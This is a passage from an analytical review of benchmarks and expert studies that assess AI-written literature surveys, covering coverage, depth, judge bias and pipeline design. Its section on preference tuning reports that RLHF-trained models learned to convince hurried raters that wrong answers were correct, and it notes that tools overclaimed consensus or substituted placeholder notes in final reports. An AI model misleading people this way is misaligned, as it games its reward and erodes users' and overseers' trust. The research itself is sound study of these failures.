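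The matching is imperfect. Two experts checked a sample of 100 extraction and matching decisions and agreed with 78 percent of the model's matches. Zhang and colleagues report that the critical-judgement score correlates with human ratings at 0.79 over 30 surveys. Six of the 30 are the expert surveys, which score 1 by definition, while the generated ones average about 0.1. The correlation could be high just because the raters preferred the expert surveys, so it's weak evidence that the score can rank generated surveys.

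The check on factual claims has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues treat the low scores as a sign of hallucination, but the check only tests whether the expert survey supports each claim, so a true claim from a paper the expert didn't discuss counts as a failure.

Topic choice also lowers the scores. AutoSurvey and SurveyForge draw on databases of computer-science papers, but half of the topics come from fields such as immunology and economics. On those topics, both systems score much lower for finding influential papers and citing them faithfully, but almost the same for outline structure. A system can evidently produce a well-organised survey without access to the field's literature.

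#### What GRADE measures

Some qualities, such as the novelty of a survey's framework, have no list of items to match. For these, Zhang and colleagues use a procedure called GRADE. A judge model first writes a rubric for the topic, with a weight for each criterion. It then scores the generated survey and the expert survey on each criterion from 0 to 10, and the weighted totals G (generated) and H (human) give

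GRADE = G / (G + H)

A score of 0.5 means that the two surveys are equally good. The scale compresses differences, so a generated survey with a total of 6 against the expert's 8 gets 0.43, and even one with half the expert's total gets 0.33.

LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored slightly above 0.5 on all three GRADE measures, and the other systems mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.5. These scores are weak evidence of whether the systems match experts, because they depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues had three models score the same 20 generated surveys on how well they apply an organising framework. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the generated survey in 18 cases, while GPT-5-mini preferred the expert survey in all 20. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.51, and its scores varied much more between surveys. GRADE is still a rating, but the written rubric makes it easier to see why the judges disagree. GPT-4.1-mini's rubric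 gave credit for clear organisation, while GPT-5-mini's included criteria for evidence, trade-offs and research gaps.

### What happens when the sources are supplied

A generated survey can miss a point because the system never found the relevant paper, or because it found the paper and failed to use it. *DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures by giving every model the papers cited in the corresponding human-written survey, so the models only have to read and write. The 96 tasks come mostly from computer science, and the papers for a single task often run to more than a million words.

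Each task has a checklist of about 200 items. A language model drafted the items from the human survey, and six computer-science experts edited them and discarded the bad tasks. About 128 items per task are general points from the survey. The other 72 or so cover explicit requests in the prompt, such as a table of datasets for training reasoning models, with the size of each and the source of its questions and answers. The prompt includes these requests because two good authors might organise the same literature differently, and a model can't be expected to match the human author's structure without being told it.

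The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, gives 1 point for an item that the report covers correctly, 0 for an omission and −1 for an error. The items come in groups, and a report gets full marks for a group once its points reach a threshold, which may be lower than the number of items. If a group lists ten methods and the threshold is 8, a report that gets six right, gets one wrong and omits three has 5 of the 8 points needed and scores 62.5 percent.

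The models wrote each report in one of two ways. In the first, they read a summary of every paper and wrote the whole report in a single pass. In the second, they planned the report, read selected papers in full and wrote it section by section. The scores are percentages, and precision shows how often the report was correct about the items it covered:

| Model | Score, single pass | Score, in stages | Precision, single pass | Precision, in stages |
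|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 85.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 35.5 | 79.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 17.3 | 69.5 | 90.1 |

No model reached 40 percent, even though all the sources were available. GPT-5.2's staged score is somewhat too low as a measure of its ability, because in 37 tasks it replaced parts of the final report with notes that the draft was unchanged. On the other 59 tasks it scored 37.0.

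The reports written in stages are rarely wrong about the items they cover, so they lose most of their points for omissions. A reader who checks such a report for errors would find few and might conclude that it is good.

The explicit requests are the fairest part of this test because the prompt specifies what to include. GPT-5.2 scored only 36.1 percent on them in a single pass and 26.2 percent in stages. OpenAI Deep Research did best, with 41.8 percent on a subset of 39 tasks, although it often cited only some of the papers it was allowed to use. Differences in taste between authors can't easily explain these low scores. The single-pass models may have scored low partly because they worked from summaries, which can leave out details that a table needs.

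In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in shorter texts. They asked systems to write the related-work section of a research paper, which reviews earlier studies, and compared the results with the human-written sections of 63 papers. An LLM judge preferred the organisation of OpenAI Deep Research's version in 86 percent of comparisons, but its sections contained only 39 percent of the key facts in the human ones. Patel and colleagues' own system, which used GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, covered 31 percent of the key facts when it searched for papers itself. It covered 53 percent when they supplied all the important papers that the human authors had cited, so better search closes only part of the gap.

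### How would a second human survey score?

All these tests use a human text as the answer key, but a good text could differ from it. A second reviewer of the reminder studies might compare costs instead of clinics and never mention transport. That review would fail the question about the rural clinic and score badly on shared critical judgements, even if it were just as useful.

The obvious remedy is to give the same test to a second human survey on the same topic. Its score would show how much of the shortfall comes from ordinary differences between authors. None of the four benchmarks includes such a baseline:

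- SurveyBench sets the human survey's score on topic-specific questions at 10, without a second survey for comparison.
- Bloom-Eval's appendices check the matching step, the correlation with human raters and the effect of changing the judge, but Zhang and colleagues never score one expert survey against another.
- DeepSynth-Eval does report a human score of 96.1 percent, but it comes from testing each survey on its own checklist. This shows that the judge recognises the required content when it is there.
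- DeepScholar-Bench gives the human text a score of 1 for key facts by definition. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the human author's references are only one reasonable selection among many.

*SurveyForge*'s separate benchmark likewise relies on a single reference: *SurveyForge* (2025) describes choosing one highest-quality survey for each topic.

Medical researchers sometimes review the reviews in their field, which provides some evidence of how much human reviews differ. *How explicable are differences between reviews* compared eight reviews of physical activity programmes that addressed similar questions. The reviews included 28 studies in total, 22 of which appeared in only one review. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption* covers 30 reviews of software that supports clinical decisions. Of the 721 studies in those reviews, 85 percent appeared in only one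 review, and 85 percent of the possible pairs of reviews had no study in common.

Overlap isn't always that low. *Exercise and physical activity for fatigue, disease activity and immune-inflammatory outcomes* found very high overlap among reviews of exercise for people with lupus. The studies in eight of the reviews were all contained in at least one other review. The usual measure is the corrected covered area, which is 0 percent if no study appears in more than one review and 100 percent if every review includes every study. For r studies, c reviews and N inclusions in total, it is

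(N − r) / (rc − r)

Overlap was 19.6 percent among the lupus reviews and 0.6 percent among the reviews of clinical software. So even overlap that researchers call very high can be far from complete.

These figures measure which studies the reviews include, so they don't translate directly into scores on questions or critical judgements. Two authors can reach the same criticism from different papers, or disagree after reading the same ones. Medical reviews also tend to ask narrower questions than computer science surveys, and small differences in those questions can exclude many studies. Still, given these figures, we can't safely assume that a second expert would score close to 10 out of 10.

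The missing baseline could greatly change how the results should be interpreted. If a second human survey scored 7 on SurveyBench's specific questions, AutoSurvey's 1.58 would be less than a quarter of the human level. If it scored 2.5, AutoSurvey would be at nearly two thirds. The missing baseline matters less for comparisons between systems, since all are graded against the same answer key, although a longer survey still has an advantage.

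Bloom-Eval's measure of citation faithfulness, an F1 score that combines citation recall and precision, shows how much a real human score can matter. SurveyX scored 0.37, which is far below a perfect score of 1 but only 0.10 below the 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues found for the expert surveys.

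## What do experts find missing when they read generated reviews?

Unlike a quiz or checklist built from one human survey, an expert reader can credit a good point that the survey's author left out and notice faults that nobody thought to list. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree.

The largest set of expert judgements on generated reviews comes from LitReview Arena, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They drew topics from a pool of more than 3,000 well-cited surveys on AI and recruited 105 researchers who had written AI papers. Each researcher filled in a questionnaire about their field and publications, and Zhao and colleagues matched them to topics they knew. For each pair of anonymous drafts, the experts answered five questions:

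- Which draft cites the more complete and appropriate set of papers?
- Which one better supports its key claims with citations?
- Which one better organises earlier work into categories or comparisons?
- Which one more clearly identifies important research gaps that aren't obvious?
- Which one would you rather use as a starting point?

The experts could look up the cited papers and had to give written reasons. They were told not to reward fluency, a large number of citations or generic remarks about future work. The roughly 3,000 judgements therefore show what experts prefer when they are trying to ignore surface qualities.

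### How often do experts prefer the human draft?

Experts chose the better starting point in 904 comparisons between a human draft and a machine draft. They chose the machine draft 208 times, or 23.0 percent of the time. The paper's abstract presents this as the win rate of the strongest current systems, but the figure pools all nine systems tested, including weak ones.

The Elo formula turns the ratings into a separate estimate for the best system, GPT-5.2:

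| Question | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Difference | Expected win rate of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1787 | 1633 | 155 | 29% |
| Claim support | 1566 | 1537 | 29 | 46% |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 | 180 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1522 | 1273 | 249 | 19% |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 | 220 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 is nearly level with the human drafts on claim support and furthest behind on research suggestions.

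The exact percentages are doubtful because they don't fit the pooled result. The ratings imply that GPT-5.2 would win 22 percent of its comparisons with human drafts, Sonar Deep Research 10 percent, and each of the other seven systems less than 5 percent. The pooled rate should then be well below 22 percent, but it is 23.0 percent. The ratings probably exaggerate the gap between human and machine drafts, so the pattern across the five questions is more informative than any single figure.

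That pattern also differs between systems. For eight of the nine, the largest gap is in coverage. Only GPT-5.2 has its largest deficits in structure and research suggestions, the two areas that Zhao and colleagues emphasise as the weakest. Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote its drafts without an agent's search tools, trails the human drafts by 658 points on coverage and 325 on structure.

Two smaller tests gave opposite results on whether generated reviews fall further behind human drafts on structure or on coverage. In a biology pilot, three agents including GPT-5.2 trailed the human drafts by an average of 536 points on structure and 485 on research suggestions, but by only 246 on coverage. On a subset of the AI topics, Zhao and colleagues also tested SurveyForge and Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent. Both came close to the human drafts on structure, with expected win rates of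 45 and 48 percent, but did worse on coverage, with 26 and 32 percent. SurveyForge models its outlines on human ones, which may explain its good result on structure.

Zhao and colleagues don't say who wrote the human drafts or how long they were. If the drafts come from the well-cited surveys that supplied the topics, they are better than typical reviews, and some experts may have recognised them.

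### Drafts that read like bibliographies

Zhao and colleagues write that the machine drafts often resemble efficient bibliographies. Like the listing paragraph about appointment reminders, such a draft describes each paper without showing how the approaches relate.

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, who study how food systems become more sustainable, compared reviews of that literature written by Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Writing literature reviews with AI*, March 2026). They started from a pool of 280 papers. Review A covered the 31 papers that Claude had rated most relevant, and Review B covered 31 that the researchers had chosen. Only six papers were in both sets. The researchers knew which review was which and gave no scores, so their comparison is a close reading, not a measurement.

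Both reviews looked competent at first. On a second reading, Lahlou and colleagues found sentences that described a study without giving its findings. One sentence in Review A, for example, mentions that a study of European farming "identifies how" learning networks frame adaptation strategies, but leaves out what the study found. They suspect that this habit comes from abstracts, which in the social sciences often describe a paper's problem and method but omit the results. Review A also sorted the papers into categories without explaining what causes what. It mentioned information networks in several sections, for instance, but never made clear their role in spreading changes through a food system.

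Review B was mostly precise, although one passage used correct figures to make a misleading point. The passage reported that nature conservation provides less than 10 percent of income for 81 percent of participating Dutch farms, and concluded that this raises doubts about market-based change. The original paper used those figures to show that subsidies had been essential. An automatic citation check could easily miss the discrepancy because the numbers match the source.

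Review B also left out 11 of its 31 papers. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding the missing papers and working them in, which by their estimate is longer than it takes to draft a review from existing notes.

An older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, produced similar lists. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had it write 20 reviews on AI in education to test whether a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would improve them. Ten reviews used a long window, and the other ten used a short one with three rounds of writing to reach a similar length.

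The long-window reviews tended to cite more of the relevant literature, but they were also more repetitive, and one-sentence summaries made up more of their text. A review on ethics and bias in education listed a study of how brokers bring researchers together, a study of postdoctoral training and a study of AI agents playing the video game StarCraft. It cited nothing by two researchers whom the raters considered essential on the topic. The system searched only two open databases, which may explain the omission.

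### Missing judgement about importance and certainty

An expert knows which papers in a field matter most and which findings are still in dispute. Generated reviews often get both wrong, even when the model has all the papers.

The most recent evidence comes from *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, November 2026), which compares AI tools with a published human review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The human review's systematic search for the term found 102 articles, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it only in passing.

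Finding the articles depended mostly on access. Without a university login, the best of five tools found 42 of the 102 articles. With a login, OpenAI's Codex found 82 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79. Lack of access may also explain some of the coverage gap in LitReview Arena, since many journals are behind paywalls.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5). All three tools identified the 18 substantial articles. But of the 84 articles that only mentioned the topic in passing, Claude Code also classed 34 as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. A review that relied on such judgements would exaggerate how much research there is on the topic.

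Each tool also synthesized the literature on ten themes, and two storm experts read the results without knowing which tool had written which. One was the lead author of the human review, and the other had no part in it. Both found the section on where the literature agrees overconfident. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade claiming consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

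The experts also found several errors that take knowledge of the field to spot. One synthesis said that a warm conveyor belt, a rising current of warm air, brings cooler air. Another described the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so checking the synthesis against its sources would not have caught it. None of the three tools recognised that Spain lies on the path of air coming from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume originates.

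Experts in other fields have made similar complaints. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, four specialists assessed a machine-written review on cross-education, in which training one limb also strengthens the other. One found that it presented little-studied findings as established, and another that it gave minor findings the same weight as major ones. In LitReview Arena, an expert marked down a draft by Claude Opus 4.5 on the brain's dopamine system because it didn't explain that the field has no unified account of how the system works.

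### Are the research gaps real?

Review A in the food-systems comparison ended by calling for research on power, culture and the experience of the Global South. Review B, which the same model wrote from papers the researchers had chosen, showed that others had already studied these questions extensively. Claude had left those studies out when it selected the papers for Review A, and so presented a plausible research gap that did not exist in the literature.

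A reader who has only Review A can't discover this mistake. The sentence follows naturally from the papers the review cites, and an LLM judge given the same text would have no basis for flagging it. Checking whether a research gap is real requires searching for work the review doesn't mention.

The storm study found more favourable results. Its prompt asked each tool to name the remaining gaps. NotebookLM only repeated four that the articles stated, but Codex and Claude inferred others from what the articles lacked. Codex proposed tracing the origin of the air across many plume events and studying plumes that produced no storms, both of which the human review also recommends. Claude pointed out that some articles apply the plume's name to the dry air aloft and others to the moist air beneath it, which is one of the human review's central findings.

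These gaps are specific enough for a researcher to act on. The main criticism, from the human review's lead author, was that all three tools drifted towards topics broader than the Spanish plume, such as modelling small-scale cloud processes.

The tools had some help, though. They received a complete set of articles, whereas Review A covered articles Claude had selected itself. Four of the ten themes in the prompt also reflected concerns from the human review. That review had been public for more than a year, so it may have been in the models' training data. The result shows that recent models can identify real gaps under good conditions, but not how often they do so when they also have to find the papers.

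### What experts rated well

The two storm experts scored each synthesis from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These are their averages over the ten themes:

| Expert | Tool | Writing | Depth | Accuracy | Insight | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author of the human review | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| | Codex | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| | Claude | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
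| Independent expert | NotebookLM | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| | Codex | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| | Claude | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Both experts scored every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. The independent expert called some of the text "fine, but quite uninsightful", which is consistent with the scores in the lower half of the table. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that both experts found little insight. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lead author's score of 4.2 for Claude's insight, only 0.1 below its score for accuracy. The lead author had spent more time with these articles than almost anyone, and still rated Claude's synthesis 4.4 for usefulness.

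The low scores for insight may also reflect the prompt, which required a source and page number for every claim and penalised unsupported statements but did not call for interpretation. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may have responded cautiously as a result. The experts also didn't score the human review on the same criteria, so it's unclear what score a good review would have received.

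The tools also quoted accurately on the whole. When they built a database with one quotation per article, all 100 of Codex's quotations and all 101 of Claude's appeared word for word in the source. NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. The two quotations in its synthesis were also faulty. One had the wrong page number, and the other came from a referee's comment, not the cited article.

The raters gave all 20 of Gemini's reviews on AI in education at least a "good", with totals between 52 and 61 out of 75. The scores were this high despite the raters' complaints about description and missing works because only 3 of the rubric's 15 criteria concern synthesis, critical analysis or research gaps. Most of the others cover things like grammar, spelling, reference formatting and academic tone, and varied use of conjunctions is worth as many points as critical analysis. A review with the lowest score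 on all three substance criteria and full marks on the other twelve would total 63, which counts as "excellent" on the scale.

The effect of the context window also doesn't show in the total. Raters found the long-window reviews more repetitive and more descriptive, but these averaged 56.9 and the short-window ones 55.4, a negligible difference. One of the three authors works for ResearchPal, which sells a tool for writing literature reviews, so some caution is warranted about the favourable labels.

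### How much do the experts agree?

The experts in LitReview Arena mostly agreed on which draft they would rather use, but much less on the reasons. Two experts who judged the same pair of drafts agreed on overall usefulness 86 percent of the time and on coverage 83 percent. They agreed on structure 64 percent of the time, and on claim support and on research suggestions 55.6 percent each, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance.

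These figures probably come from a small sample. Zhao and colleagues don't give its size, but every figure is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests 36 pairs of votes. If so, the true agreement on research suggestions could be between about 40 and 70 percent.

Agreement among experts on claim support was low. If they were partly guessing, their votes would drift towards an even split, so GPT-5.2's 46 percent win rate may mean only that experts found it hard to tell which draft had better support. Agreement on research suggestions was equally low, but the human drafts had a clear lead there, which guessing alone wouldn't produce.

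The two storm experts agreed even less. They gave the same score in 24 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected if they had picked from the five scores at random. One ranked Claude first and the other ranked Codex first. Their written comments are better evidence than their scores, since both independently described the same overconfidence.

Zhao and colleagues argue that structure and research suggestions drive the experts' overall preference. Across nine systems and the human drafts, ratings on these two questions have rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with overall usefulness, compared with 0.90 for coverage. But with only ten points, a few differences in rank account for the gap. Grok 4, for example, ranks fifth for coverage and eighth overall. Claim support, which Zhao and colleagues leave out of this comparison, also has a correlation of 0.96 when calculated from their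 ratings. Better systems tend to be better at everything, so the correlations can't identify which quality the experts cared about most.

The paper's appendix describes two individual verdicts, and in both the expert preferred the structure of one draft but chose the other overall. In one, on ways to validate medical image analysis, the expert chose the draft that covered more of the topic and connected the choice of metric to clinical risks. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they show that good organisation doesn't always decide an expert's preference.

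The votes can't fully separate style from substance either, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper. Experts may be as prone to a halo effect as LLM judges, regardless of the instructions.

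## Why do models write fluent but thin reviews, and what narrows the gap?

The experts' complaints have at least two possible explanations. Most survey-writing systems split the work into many small steps, and a model can't compare two studies it never reads together. Training may also contribute, because people who rate answers in a hurry tend to reward text that sounds confident and looks complete. Researchers have tested the first explanation on literature reviews, though mostly with LLM judges, and the second on other tasks.

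### Where a pipeline loses the comparison

Many later systems keep AutoSurvey's four steps of retrieval, outlining, drafting and polishing. Suppose one of these systems has to review research on missed clinic appointments and has the reminder studies by Alder, Brandt and Costa in its database.

The retrieval step represents each paper as a list of numbers (an embedding) and picks the papers whose numbers are closest to those of the topic. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that this finds papers on the same subject without recording how they relate to each other. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom returns papers that confirm the claim, refute it, or mention the treatment and symptom for some other reason. Alder's and Brandt's studies would have almost the same embeddings, although one found a large effect and the other almost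 none. This argument is based on how embeddings work and doesn't measure how often the problem spoils a survey. A model that later reads both studies carefully could still notice the disagreement.

The outline step makes that less likely. According to Wang and colleagues, AutoSurvey uses only abstracts at this stage and randomly divides its 1,200 papers into batches of 30,000 tokens. The model drafts an outline for each batch and then merges the outlines. At perhaps 250 tokens per abstract, there would be ten batches, so any two papers would have about a one in ten chance of sharing a batch. If Alder's and Brandt's papers are in different batches, the model has little basis for planning a section on why their results differ.

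For each subsection, the system then searches for 60 papers that match the planned content and gives the model up to the first 1,500 tokens of each. That is about 1,100 words, often little more than the introduction. Brandt's finding that patients had no transport would probably come later in the paper, so the model would never read it. The model also drafts the subsections in parallel, so it can't draw on the one about city clinics when it writes the one about rural clinics.

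In the last step, the model revises each subsection together with the ones directly before and after it to improve readability, remove repetition and correct citations. This makes the text smoother, but the model still can't compare distant sections.

Dividing the work doesn't necessarily make a review worse. In DeepSynth-Eval, models scored higher when they wrote in stages than in a single pass, but when writing in stages they also read full papers instead of summaries. Parallel drafting plausibly contributes to thin reviews, but none of the studies here isolates its effect.

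### What happens when a system reads whole papers?

In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute thin surveys to two of these design choices, relying on abstracts and processing papers in isolation. Their system, which is separate from DeepSurvey-Bench, changes both. It finds papers by following citations, reads the full text where available, and takes notes on each paper's contribution, methods, experiments, assumptions and limitations. It then sorts the papers into groups that can overlap. For each group, it graphs which papers extend or replace others, builds a comparison table, and answers questions that span several papers. A separate agent reads the code that some papers publish. The system plans the survey only after these steps, then writes it and revises it over several rounds.

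Yang and colleagues compared DeepSurvey with AutoSurvey, SurveyForge and two other systems on 25 topics from five fields. Every system ran on MiMo-V2.5, a model from Xiaomi, and the same model scored the surveys from 1 to 10. DeepSurvey scored 7.90 for depth, and SurveyForge, the runner-up, scored 7.49. To see which parts of the system mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of DeepSurvey | Depth |
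|---|---|
| Full system | 7.90 |
| Without reading code | 7.66 |
| Without revision rounds | 7.36 |
| Without cross-paper analysis | 7.35 |
| Abstracts instead of full papers | 7.22 |
| Fixed database instead of citation search | 7.05 |
| Without planned outline and citation checks | 6.38 |

Replacing full papers with abstracts lowered DeepSurvey's depth score by 0.68 points, and skipping the cross-paper analysis lowered it by 0.55. The system's average scores varied by only about 2 percent between runs, so these drops are unlikely to be noise. This is the most direct evidence that pipeline design makes surveys thinner. But skipping the revision rounds lowered the score about as much as skipping the cross-paper analysis, and writing without an outline lowered it the most, so the depth score seems to respond to almost any improvement in the process.

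The depth score is also an average of four criteria, and DeepSurvey's lead over SurveyForge varies widely among them. It is 0.73 points for future directions, 0.58 for novelty and insights, and 0.30 for specificity, but only 0.04 for critical analysis. DeepSurvey was designed to compare papers and SurveyForge wasn't, yet they scored almost the same for critical analysis. Either the comparisons in DeepSurvey's notes mostly don't make it into the text, or the judge's scores don't reflect them when they do.

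DeepSurvey's overall lead in depth over the next best system held with both judges, at 0.79 points with GPT-5-mini and 0.96 with Gemini 3 Flash. The three usual criteria of coverage, structure and relevance would not have shown this lead, because AutoSurvey and DeepSurvey both got 5 out of 5 on each when Yang and colleagues scored them with AutoSurvey's original rubric.

Comparisons of this kind mean little unless every system runs on the same model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic AutoSurvey* that their system scored 8.18 out of 10 and AutoSurvey 4.77. Their system groups papers by title and abstract and instructs the writing agent to compare across groups. But it ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.1, while AutoSurvey ran on the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B to save money. When Yang and colleagues ran AutoSurvey on MiMo-V2.5, it scored 8.25 under Liu and colleagues' scoring weights.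 The judges and some of the criteria differ, but the weaker model probably accounts for much of the original gap.

#### Experts preferred DeepSurvey to human surveys

For each of six topics, Yang and colleagues also had four students or researchers with relevant experience compare DeepSurvey's survey with a human one, without telling them which was which. They preferred DeepSurvey overall in 20 of 24 judgements and for depth in all 24, but for writing quality in only 12. DeepSurvey's advantage over the human surveys was therefore in depth rather than writing, the opposite of what we would expect from fluent but thin reviews.

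This result is hard to reconcile with LitReview Arena, where experts usually preferred the human drafts. DeepSurvey may be better than the systems tested there. The six human surveys also date from 2025 and cover fast-moving subjects such as AI agents, so a system running in 2026 could draw on newer work. The instructions may have helped DeepSurvey too, since they defined depth partly as fine-grained technical detail and concrete research suggestions, which it is designed to supply. Finally, six topics is a small sample, even if many people judge each one.

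#### A survey as research material

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a survey helps someone do research. The "someone" was a coding agent, Codex running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its task was to improve neural networks that solve equations from physics. The agent had eight hours and at most one survey as its only literature. Yang and colleagues ran each condition three times and reported the best run. The last column, calculated from their results, leaves out one of the four equations:

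| Survey given to the agent | Average error, all four equations | Average error without the wave equation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Human | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| SurveyForge | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSurvey | 1.5% | 1.7% |

With DeepSurvey's survey, the agent beat the best published results on average. But its whole advantage over having no survey came from the wave equation, and it did just as well without one on the other three equations. Yang and colleagues still conclude that the survey gave the agent a deeper understanding of the problem.

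The agent's log makes the wave result harder to credit to the survey. The agent searched the survey for techniques suited to wave equations, found only two passing mentions and then devised its own method. The survey's general analysis may still have helped it devise that method, as Yang and colleagues argue. But only the best of three runs was reported, so one lucky idea could also explain the result.

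### Using the comparisons that authors have already written

A system can take some of the relationships between papers from the papers themselves, since most include a related-work section in which the authors say how earlier studies differ. Lin and colleagues built InsightRAG to collect these statements. It starts from one paper on the topic and follows citations in both directions, adding a paper only if it fits the topic and an author has written a passage relating it to a paper already in the set. It stores that passage, which might describe an improvement, an extension, a comparison or a criticism, with the link between the two papers.

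InsightRAG then uses the passages to organise the survey. Let w(c, p) be the number of passages that connect paper p with category c. If four later papers cite Brandt's study as evidence on transport and one cites it as evidence on reminders, the weights are 4 and 1. The system looks for the set of categories C, and the assignment A of each paper to one category, that maximise

Σ w(c, p) + Σ w(A(p), p) − λ|C|

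The first sum runs over all chosen categories and papers, so it favours categories that many authors use. The second favours putting each paper where most authors put it. The last term penalises having many categories. Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so the system builds an approximate solution and a language model revises it.

Across ten computer-science topics, InsightRAG found 41 percent of the papers that the human-written surveys cite, while no other search method or survey system in the comparison found more than 11 percent. Following citations forward to later papers mattered most. Without this step, InsightRAG found only 9 percent.

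Better retrieval improved the content much less. InsightRAG's surveys contained 60 percent of the human surveys' key points, compared with 53 percent for a plain language model and 63 percent for AutoSurvey, which had found only 6 percent of the papers. The plain model's categories matched the groupings in authors' related-work sections almost as well as InsightRAG's, scoring 0.78 against 0.80. Current models apparently already contain a good deal of information about how these fields are organised. InsightRAG's clearest advantage is that its citations support its claims far more often.

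Six experts compared InsightRAG's surveys with those of an earlier system, SurveyGen, and all six preferred InsightRAG's. They often found SurveyGen's surveys broader and more like lists, while InsightRAG's traced how a problem and its solutions developed. The comparison covered only two topics, and on both InsightRAG had found more than 60 percent of the papers in the human surveys, well above its average. Those human surveys were reports by two of InsightRAG's developers, although none of the six experts had worked on the system.

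The experts noticed that some subtopics were still placed side by side with no real connection. This may be because InsightRAG assigns each paper to exactly one category, lets each section cite only its own papers, and writes the sections independently. Only the higher-level sections describe how their subtopics relate. Limiting which papers a section can cite probably also helps with citations, because the model has fewer papers to confuse. DeepSurvey, by contrast, lets a paper belong to several groups.

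### Does more computation help?

In LitReview Arena, search agents used an average of 122,300 tokens per review, while plain language models, which answer directly, used 8,100. Zhao and colleagues describe this as using fifteen times the computation to get better reviews. On average, experts rated the agents' reviews above the plain models' but still below human drafts.

The average is misleading because one agent, Sonar Deep Research, used 322,000 tokens. The other three agents averaged about 56,000, seven times as many as the plain models. The highest-rated system, GPT-5.2, used 38,000, the fewest of the four agents. Claude Opus 4.5 used 5,500 without search tools and was still rated above the deep research agents from OpenAI and Qwen. The agents also mostly used different models from the ones tested without search, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes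 from searching.

How a system uses its tokens may matter more than how many it uses. In Yang and colleagues' tests, where all the systems ran on the same model, DeepSurvey used 2.3 million tokens per survey, AutoSurvey 2.9 million and SurveyForge 4.6 million. DeepSurvey got the highest depth score of the three with the fewest tokens, but it took about 23 minutes per survey, compared with 14 or 15 for the other two.

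### What tuning on human preferences rewards

Most chatbots are trained partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will choose. The scores are usually fitted with the same Bradley–Terry model that produces LitReview Arena's ratings.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. Anything that makes people choose an answer raises its score, whether or not it makes the answer better. Suppose two drafts explain why Alder's and Brandt's results differ, and only one is correct. A rater with five minutes can't read both studies, so the rater will choose the more convincing draft. The training then rewards explanations for being convincing.

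Experiments support parts of this account. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that preference ratings cover many kinds of error fairly well but give too little weight to factual mistakes. They also had models write more and less assertive versions of their answers, and annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

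In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people that an answer was correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the reading questions and 18.3 percent for the programs.

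*DeepTRACE*, a later audit that Rasheed and colleagues discuss, is consistent with these findings. It found that deep research agents often give one-sided and overconfident answers to questions open to debate, and that their citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 percent. The audit doesn't identify a cause, and poor retrieval could produce the same behaviour.

None of these experiments involved literature reviews. They show that hurried raters reward confident text and that training can exploit this, but they don't show that such training makes reviews thin. To test this directly, researchers could have the same model write reviews from identical sources before and after preference tuning, then ask experts to compare them.

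The effect could also run the other way, because raters may like detailed answers. A simpler explanation for the lists is that models learn from published surveys, many of which are also lists. In 2002, Webster and Watson were already warning human authors about reviews that resemble a phone book. More than half of the published surveys that annotators scored for DeepSurvey-Bench fell short of its standard. A model that imitates the typical survey would write a fairly thin one even without preference tuning.

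### Can feedback improve a weak survey?

If models write lists mainly out of habit, telling them what is missing should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 40 generated surveys that had scored poorly for academic value on DeepSurvey-Bench. They gave each system the benchmark's feedback on its survey for each criterion and had it revise the text once without changing the topic, outline or references. The revised surveys scored higher on all seven criteria, including comparison and critical analysis.

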